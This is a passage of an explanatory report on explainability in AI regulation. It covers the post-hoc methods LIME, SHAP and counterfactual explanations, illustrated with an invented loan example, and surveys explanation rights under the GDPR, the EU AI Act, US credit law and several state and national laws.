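# Explainability requirements in AI regulation: explanations, accountability and root-cause analysis

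## What it means to explain an AI prediction

Explainability requirements oblige the makers or users of an AI system to account for its outputs to others, such as the person a decision affects or the authority that supervises the firm. They come up mostly where a system predicts something about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a scan shows disease, and an institution acts on the prediction. Many of the systems that predict best work in ways that nobody, including their developers, can fully follow. Regulators have to decide whether to require explanations of these systems anyway, for whom, and in how much depth.

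Regulators and their advisers disagree about explainability requirements. Some hold that institutions owe reasons to anyone they make decisions about. Others would rather see proof that a system is fit for purpose, meaning that it has been shown to do a stated job, under stated conditions, well enough for the stakes. Some also worry that disclosure itself does harm through function creep, the gradual use of data or a system for purposes other than the original one. Much of this disagreement is real, but a fair amount arises because people use the word "explanation" for quite different things.

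### Why learned models are opaque

Programmers write the rules of a conventional program, but a learned model's rules come from training. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the model's outputs for a large set of past cases roughly match the known answers. The resulting rule exists only as those numbers.

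Some models are simple enough that a person can read the rule they use to make predictions. These are usually called interpretable models. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a loan officer can see how another £1,000 of income changes a score. Short rule lists, small decision trees and points tables are just as easy to read.

A prediction is harder to explain when the model has many weights and its inputs interact. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, built a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. By their count it had 941 weights, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion. In a neural network the effect of an input such as income can also depend on everything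 else about the applicant, whereas in a plain linear model it is the same for everybody. There is then no single answer to how much income counts. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), adds that language models choose each next word by a random draw from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce two different answers.

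An opaque model, or black box, is a model whose path from input to output is too complex for a person to follow. Secrecy is a separate matter. Anyone who holds the file can print all 941 weights and will be little wiser for it. (People also use "black box" for a model that its owner keeps confidential. A court order can open that kind.)

Some AI systems are partly explainable. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) describes an eye-disease system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital that uses two networks in sequence. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of visible features, such as haemorrhages, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis with a confidence percentage. Both networks are opaque, but a clinician can check the map against the scan. Cases like this are one reason Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree, where a supervisor assessing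 a model may conclude "yes, to a certain extent".

### How, why and what happened

Transparency means giving people outside a system information about it, whether or not that information explains any particular output. If a lender published every weight in the neural network it uses to assess credit, it would be transparent, but applicants could not tell from the weights why they were approved or rejected.

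The next two terms, explainability and interpretability, cause most of the confusion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human (why this output?), and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings (how did the model arrive at it?). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses the two questions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), where explainability answers "how", interpretability answers "why", and transparency answers "what happened". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in a footnote. An earlier NIST draft (2021) instead tied transparency to whether an output is enough to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether it can support a meaningful decision. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey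 of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, treats explainability and interpretability as synonyms.

The choice of definition matters for compliance. US banking regulators define explainability as how an AI approach turns inputs into outputs, while under the OECD's AI principles, the people affected by an outcome should get easy-to-understand information. A bank could write a document that satisfies the first but not the second. From here, this report uses the BIS senses, in which explainability concerns why and interpretability concerns how.

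Even when the definitions are agreed, people dispute how interpretability and explainability relate. The BIS paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treats an interpretable model as automatically explainable. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, disagree, arguing that the weights of a linear regression will probably mean nothing to a layperson until somebody turns them into an explanation. The BIS view seems fine for a bank's model validators, but Gyevnar and colleagues look closer to the truth for the bank's customers. They also point out that computer scientists usually use "transparency" to mean a property of the algorithm, while lawyers use it more broadly to mean a quality of the dealings between a system, its owners, its users and the public. Lawyers value transparency largely because it helps to allocate blame when an output turns out wrong.

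The standard remedy for an opaque model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. This raises the issue of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes faithfulness from the accuracy of the decision, since either can be high when the other is low.

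People often ask for an explanation and get a justification, which is an argument that a decision was acceptable under a rule or standard. As Miller notes, a justification doesn't necessarily describe the process behind the decision. For example, a lender might justify refusing a loan by saying, "Borrowers with low incomes and short credit histories default more often, and our policy allows for that." This justification could be sound even if the model didn't use income to make its prediction.

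Root-cause analysis is a separate task that traces a failure back through the model, data, software and organisation to the conditions that, if corrected, would prevent it from happening again. Suppose a faulty data import dropped a digit from an applicant's ordinary income. A faithful explanation would show that a low income figure counted against her, but not why the figure was low. To find the import fault, an investigator would need the activity log (the stored record of the system's inputs, intermediate steps, outputs and actions) and would probably need to talk to the people who maintain the software.

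### Who asks, and what they want to do

Miller's survey reports that people almost never want the complete cause of an event. They want one or two causes from a very long chain, and they want to know why this event happened rather than another. They usually leave the alternative unstated, and it depends on who is asking.

- The affected person wants to know why she was refused when she expected a yes. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for her: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change next time. They argue that none of the three depends on an account of the model's internal logic.
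- The operator has an output on the screen and must decide whether to act on it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu. If the software also shows that sneezing and headache pushed towards flu and the absence of fatigue pushed against it, she can compare that with what she knows of medicine. (EU law calls the body that uses a system its deployer, and the body that develops it and puts it on the market its provider.)
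- The auditor cares about thousands of cases at once, and whether the system performs and complies across all of them. Explanations of single decisions are a weak instrument here. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is the better way to uncover systematic bias.
- The regulator wants to know whether the firm understands and controls what it is running, and whom to hold responsible if it does not.
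- The accident investigator starts from a failure and works backwards. The Royal Society notes that engineers who track malfunctions may need explanations in a different form from those that users get, and may have to examine the training data and the learning algorithm.

So one refusal might need five explanations, and official guidance increasingly accepts this. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations that each group may need a different level of detail. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has published a technical specification on how to meet the explainability objectives of different stakeholders. The main technical distinction, between global and local explanations, also matches different audiences. Global explanations describe how a model behaves overall, which suits developers, validators and regulators, while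 local explanations deal with one output, which is usually what the affected person wants.

### Three methods and one invented loan

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are the post-hoc methods that appear most often in policy documents. All three can explain a single output, and can work by running the model on altered inputs and observing the outputs.

In an invented example, a lender's opaque model gives each loan applicant a risk score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50. A reference applicant with an ordinary income and a long credit history scores 20. The real applicant has a low income and a short history, and scores 80. Running the model on the two mixed cases, a low income with a long history and an ordinary income with a short one, gives scores for all four combinations.

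| Income | Credit history | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | long | 20 | loan |
| low | long | 30 | loan |
| ordinary | short | 40 | loan |
| low | short | 80 | refusal |

Low income alone adds 10 points and short history alone adds 20, but together they add 60. The extra 30 points come from the combination, and the methods differ mainly in how they treat those points.

**LIME**

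LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to work on any model at all, in five steps:

1. Describe the case as pieces that a person can recognise and that software can switch on or off: the words of a text, patches of an image, or here "low income" and "short history".
2. Make many variants of the case by switching pieces off at random.
3. Run the opaque model on each variant and record the output.
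4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, normally a linear one with few terms, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that achieves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $\pi_x$ says what counts as close to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

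Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on message-header words like "Posting" and "Host", which could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

The loan case has only four variants. If switching off a factor halves a variant's weight, the best-fitting line assigns 30 points to low income and 40 to short history. If all four variants have equal weight, the figures become 25 and 35. If the weights fall off very steeply, the figures approach 40 and 50. Someone has to choose the setting that determines what counts as "close". In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare approximations of this sort to Newtonian physics, which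 works well within its range but misleads anyone who does not know its limits.

**SHAP**

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give post-hoc explanations that assign each input feature a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that LIME and five other methods all produce a baseline plus one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee require that the baseline and shares add up to the model's output, that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's share doesn't fall when the model changes in a way that makes the feature contribute more. Once the analyst has chosen how to represent a missing feature, only one set of numbers meets all three requirements. These numbers are the Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features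 as the players.

The procedure is to start from the reference case, switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP takes every possible order and averages:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is just the proportion of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With two features it is always one half, so

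$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 25$$

$$\phi_{\text{history}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-30) = 35$$

The shares sum to 60, the gap between the applicant and the reference. The rule in effect splits the 30 joint points in half.

Twenty features produce more than a million combinations, so for most models the software has to approximate. One of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts runs LIME's regression with special weights that force the fitted line through both end points (20 and 80 here). With those weights, LIME also returns 25 and 35.

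The loan case uses a single reference applicant, a set-up that Merrick and Taly (2019) build on in *The Explanation Game*. SHAP normally averages over many possible values for the missing features. Either way, the shares explain a score relative to a comparison, and the choice of comparison matters a great deal. If the same applicant is compared with somebody who also has a short history and scores 40, history's share drops to zero and income takes all 40 points of the new gap. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results. Even so, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which SHAP and feature importance were the explanation techniques that financial firms used most.

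**Counterfactual explanations**

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, the lender tells a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement, they keep the model fixed and search for an altered case $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ while staying as near as possible to the real case $x$:

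$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes an output that differs from the target, and the software raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The second term, $d$, measures how far the altered case is from the original. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to change only one or two features, so the final explanation can be a short sentence.

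Two correct explanations of the same network can differ greatly depending on the choice of distance $d$. One student in the law school data had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a predicted result slightly above average. With a crude distance that ignored the different scales of grades and exam scores, the explanation was that the prediction would have been exactly average if the student's grade average had been 1.5 and the exam score almost the same. With the scaled distance, the explanation was that it would have been average if the exam score had been 34 and the grades unchanged.

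Wachter and colleagues make no claim about causes in the world, either. The £45,000 statement holds everything else constant, but a person who actually raised her income by half might have changed jobs to do it. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model treated that person differently because of race, but race may still have mattered even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

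The loan case has two obvious counterfactuals. The applicant would have scored 40 with an ordinary income, or 30 with a long history. Either change alone would have secured the loan.

**What the applicant learns**

Suppose the lender sends her the Shapley values, which attribute 35 points to her short history and 25 to her low income. It could instead send the counterfactual, that either an ordinary income or a long history would have been enough for approval. Both explanations are true, but she would act differently on them. From the Shapley values, she might conclude that an ordinary income would lower her score from 80 to 55 and she would still be refused. In fact the model would have given her 40. The 25 points are the average effect of her income over the two orders in which the factors can be counted, so they don't predict what happens when she changes only one factor.

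The counterfactual is also incomplete, because it doesn't show her that history weighed more than income. She would want to know this if she meant to argue that the lender is too hard on people with short histories. Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a version of SHAP that uses counterfactual cases as the reference. With the two approved near-misses as references, this version would give 20 points to her income and 25 to her history.

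All of these figures describe how the model treats a low income combined with a short history, but they don't show why it adds 30 points for the combination. Past borrowers with both may really have defaulted far more often, or a few bad records may have skewed the training. Finding out which would require the training data.

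## What laws and regulators require today

The lender in the loan example could give the refused applicant any of several true explanations. Whether it must give one depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the software made. European data protection law entitles her to the logic of an automated decision, and the EU's newer AI Act entitles her to an account of the system's role. American credit law entitles her to the lender's principal reasons. None of these laws names a method such as SHAP or LIME.

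### The GDPR and recital 71

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. Its duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

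That list doesn't include an explanation. The closest provision is Article 15(1)(h), which gives people the right to find out, on request, whether a controller makes such decisions about them and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences. The controller normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same information without being asked, usually around the time it collects the data.

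The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71. According to that recital, the safeguards around automated decisions should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals set out the purposes of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties by themselves.

Lawyers argued for years about what this means. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted such a right in the binding text, but the final version includes it only in a non-binding recital. They also argued that because controllers must give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the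 same words, so it presumably means the same thing.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year. They argued that information must be meaningful to the person who asks for it, which requires giving her enough to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system in general could be separated from explaining a particular decision, since somebody who knows how a system works and what data went into it can work out why it produced her result.

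The first reading would allow the lender to send everybody the same paragraph, to the effect that its model estimates the risk of default from income and credit history. The second would require it to account for this refusal. (The point about working out one's own result is good for a points table. It is much weaker for a neural network, which nobody can run in her head.)

### The €10 phone contract

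The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, answered most of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The claimant, called CK in the judgment, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, rated her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her about the logic involved. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The score it disclosed also indicated very good credit standing, so the firm was apparently not explaining the assessment that had lost her the contract.

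The 2019 decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, held that the firm had already done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what exactly the firm owed her. The expert's answer was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
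- the value that the firm gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert thought the firm should also give CK the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure the GDPR requires.

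The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. Its main argument was that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively exercise their GDPR right to contest it. The Court used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which is the ordinary use of a recital. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22's own list of safeguards does not include an explanation, but the ruling supports Selbst and Powles's view that the GDPR gives people a right to one in practice.

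The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she should also understand how the controller used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller therefore does not have to publish its algorithm, and publishing it would not be enough. Nor can the controller refuse to explain the calculation because it is too complex.

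The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, welcomes this method and cites the paper by Wachter and colleagues that proposed it. It also predicts that Swiss courts will follow the ruling, since Swiss law gives a similar right to know the logic of an automated decision.

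The words "actually applied" may turn out to matter most. In effect, they legally require explanations to be faithful. CK's case shows why this requirement was needed, because the firm had to explain how its "equal weighting" result differed from the profile behind the refusal. A counterfactual that the lender checks by running the real model easily meets the requirement. LIME only approximates the model, and the judgment does not indicate how close an approximation has to be.

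The scoring firm, and not just the phone company, had a duty to CK because of an earlier ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In case C-634/21, of 7 December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise only the bank would have had to explain the decision, even though only the agency knew how the score was calculated.

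### Who weighs the trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the firm, since it generally denied people access where access would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because EU law requires courts and authorities to balance the competing interests case by case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

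A controller that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

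The arrangement is a sensible way to handle the expert's list of other people's scores. CK has no obvious need to see them, but an authority, whose staff have a duty of professional secrecy, could use them to check whether the firm described its rule accurately. However, CK must then rely on somebody else to do the checking. The ruling also gives little guidance on how to balance the competing interests. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the Vienna court more than five years after the decision CK was trying to enforce, and few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for that long.

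### The AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone. Many institutions keep an employee in the process, and the AI Act also covers those decisions. The Act came into force in August 2024 and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, marking exams, deciding on public benefits and scoring the creditworthiness of individuals. Others are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

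Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore argue that Article 13 does not require a built-in explanation method if deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

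Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements are meant to benefit the refused applicant, but neither article entitles her to any information.

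Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone refused credit by a fully automated system would therefore mostly rely on the GDPR, and Article 86 would matter more when a loan officer saw the score and made the decision himself.

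It is not yet clear how much detail "main elements" requires. A system's role is much easier to describe than its logic. To describe the role, the lender might write that a risk score decided the application, that the limit was 50 and that the applicant scored 80. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could guide courts here, which would push deployers towards explaining what produced the score of 80. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues that the legal debate overlooks how hard it is to explain such outputs reliably.

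Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include those in Articles 13 and 14 and a deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them.

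It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 begins. The Commission drafted the postponement to cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have begun on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed sections. A lender could respond to a request today by arguing that none of its systems is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already public. The lender probably has the better argument, because otherwise deployers would have to explain systems before providers had to give them the information they need to do so.

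A separate proposal, which the Commission published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which controllers may automate decisions, and would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it. Controllers could also refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data, which might worry an applicant who wants an explanation to use in a lawsuit. The proposal would not change the phrase about "the logic involved". The current GDPR text binds controllers unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, which they are handling separately from the deal on the AI Act's dates.

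### Credit refusals in the United States

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has given credit applicants a strong one since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell her that she can request one within 60 days. These requirements apply whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

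Under Regulation B, the reasons in a lender's notice to an applicant must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation expressly rejects failure to reach a qualifying score as a sufficient reason. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. It also states that the notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

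With a points table, the lender still has to identify the principal reasons, and the commentary offers two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Both methods are effectively feature attribution, and they already involved the choice of comparison that now troubles users of SHAP.

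The opaque model in the loan example does not assign separate points to income and history. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, so the lender might use SHAP. History would come first whether the lender compared her with the reference applicant or with the two approved near-misses, so the notice would be the same. With dozens of closely ranked factors, a different comparison could easily change which four the notice lists.

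The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on AI models. In Circular 2022-03, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2022), it told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, it said that lenders using complex models could not tick a reason on the Bureau's sample form if none of the listed reasons was accurate (CFPB, 2023). For example, if a model had marked an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

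The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list records, but Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons, and an applicant can still sue a lender that does not give them. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew dozens of documents at once, under a general policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance less burdensome. It did not criticise either circular in particular, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". Lenders no longer have an official reading of how Regulation B applies to AI. They also have less to fear from the Bureau, which announced that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require.

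A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The NCLC, an American consumer-law organisation that opposes the changes, lists three major ones, none of which changes the notice of reasons. One of the three is that the Bureau now takes the position that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. An applicant given a reason such as "length of credit history" might previously have used it to start a disparate-impact claim under the Act, but such a claim is now much harder to bring.

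PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning from November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. It also points out that when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender got the record. If the record came from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of the agency's report and a chance to dispute errors in it. If the lender collected the record itself, she has no agency to dispute it with.

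### Colorado and California

Outside credit, American duties come mainly from the states. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the best known, would have required deployers to give a person the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

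Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so having a human sign off does not by itself exempt an employer or insurer. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must send the person a notice describing in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The deployer must also explain in the notice how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The notice must also include instructions for exercising the rights to correct wrong data and request a human review.

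The list no longer includes reasons. The Act still mentions the principal factors behind an output in its definition of meaningful human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand them. The employee who reconsiders a refusal therefore learns the main factors, but the person who asked for the review may not be told them. The right to a review is also limited to what is "commercially reasonable".

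Colorado's approach to trade secrets is nearly the opposite of the Court of Justice's. A deployer may decide for itself to withhold a trade secret and only has to tell the person that it has withheld something. Nobody outside the firm reviews that decision unless the state attorney general, who enforces the Act, chooses to. A lender's federal credit notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains everything that both laws require.

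Much of the detail is in the attorney general's rules. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) issued a draft in August that included a presumption that an automated output materially influences the decision. According to the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026), the draft offered two alternative standards, which differed mainly in how hard it would be for a firm to rebut that presumption by pointing to independent human judgement. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted final rules, which extend to the handling of existing loans and set out when a firm may decline a human review.

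California is closer to the European model. Its privacy agency finished regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A business must notify people before using it on them and, with exceptions, let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must also explain the logic so that she can understand how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her. The regulations apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, which is a narrower test than Colorado's. They also exempt trade secrets. California's privacy statute largely excludes data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so a bank's loan applicants will often have to rely on Regulation B instead.

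### Britain and Quebec

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general restriction in Article 22 has applied only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

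Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a business that makes a fully automated decision about someone to tell them it was automated by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must also tell them what personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. They can have wrong information corrected and present their case to an employee who is able to review the decision. The statute explicitly grants most of what CK had to go to court to get under the GDPR.

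### What one applicant would receive

The table shows what the loan applicant might receive under each law if the lender did the least that seems defensible. The wording is invented. The examples assume that each law covers her loan and, for Article 86, that the postponed duties have begun to apply.

| Law | What she must learn | What the lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | the logic actually applied, on request | "We used your income and credit history. An ordinary income or a long history would have changed the result." |
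| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the decision's main elements, on request | "A risk score decided your application. The limit is 50 and you scored 80." |
| US Regulation B | the principal reasons, in the notice or on request | "Length of credit history; income." |
| Colorado | the system's role, within 30 days | "We refused your application. An automated score determined the outcome." |
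| Quebec | the data used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters, on request | "Your low income and short history together raised your score to 80, above our limit of 50." |

She could act on the European letter because it states what would have been enough. The Regulation B notice ranks the factors but doesn't show how much either would have to change. The Colorado text gives her almost no basis for challenging the decision unless she uses her other rights, although a Colorado lender would also have to send her the federal reasons.

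Suppose the refusal came from the faulty data import described earlier, which had dropped a digit from her ordinary income. The Article 86 and Colorado letters would give her no hint of the error. The Regulation B notice and the European letter would at least mention income, which might surprise her. To see the wrong figure, she would need a right of access to her data, which the GDPR, Colorado and Quebec all provide. Tracing the error to the import depends on the lender's own records and on separate duties to keep logs and report incidents.

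## The case that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Depending on where she lives, the refused loan applicant might get a two-item list of reasons or a statement of what would have changed the result. Supporters of a right to explanation think the lender owes her an explanation in either place. They make four arguments: reasons would let her correct a mistake, they would let her plan, giving them shows respect, and when the decision-maker is a government, citizens need them to judge how it uses its power. These arguments call for different kinds of explanation, so an institution can easily satisfy one without satisfying another.

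Much of the philosophical debate starts from Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, which must protect an important and widely shared interest, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden. She argues that a right to explanation protects informed self-advocacy, the ability to put your interests to the people who decide and to act effectively under their rules. This ability matters most in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices, and many employers and lenders. The argument also applies to decisions made without computers, like those of the human officials in Kafka's *The Trial*, where Josef K. never learns the charge against him.

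### Correcting mistakes

In 2009, Washington, D.C. began scoring its schoolteachers with a model called IMPACT, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whom Vredenburgh quotes, asked how the city could defend judging its staff by a score it could not explain.

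People can't challenge criteria they don't know about. The Cardiff University blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024) gives the example of a college applicant who discovers that her gender or taste in music counted in the decision, and so knows that the college treated her unfairly. The post adds that institutions should not make high-stakes decisions with an AI system whose decisions nobody can explain.

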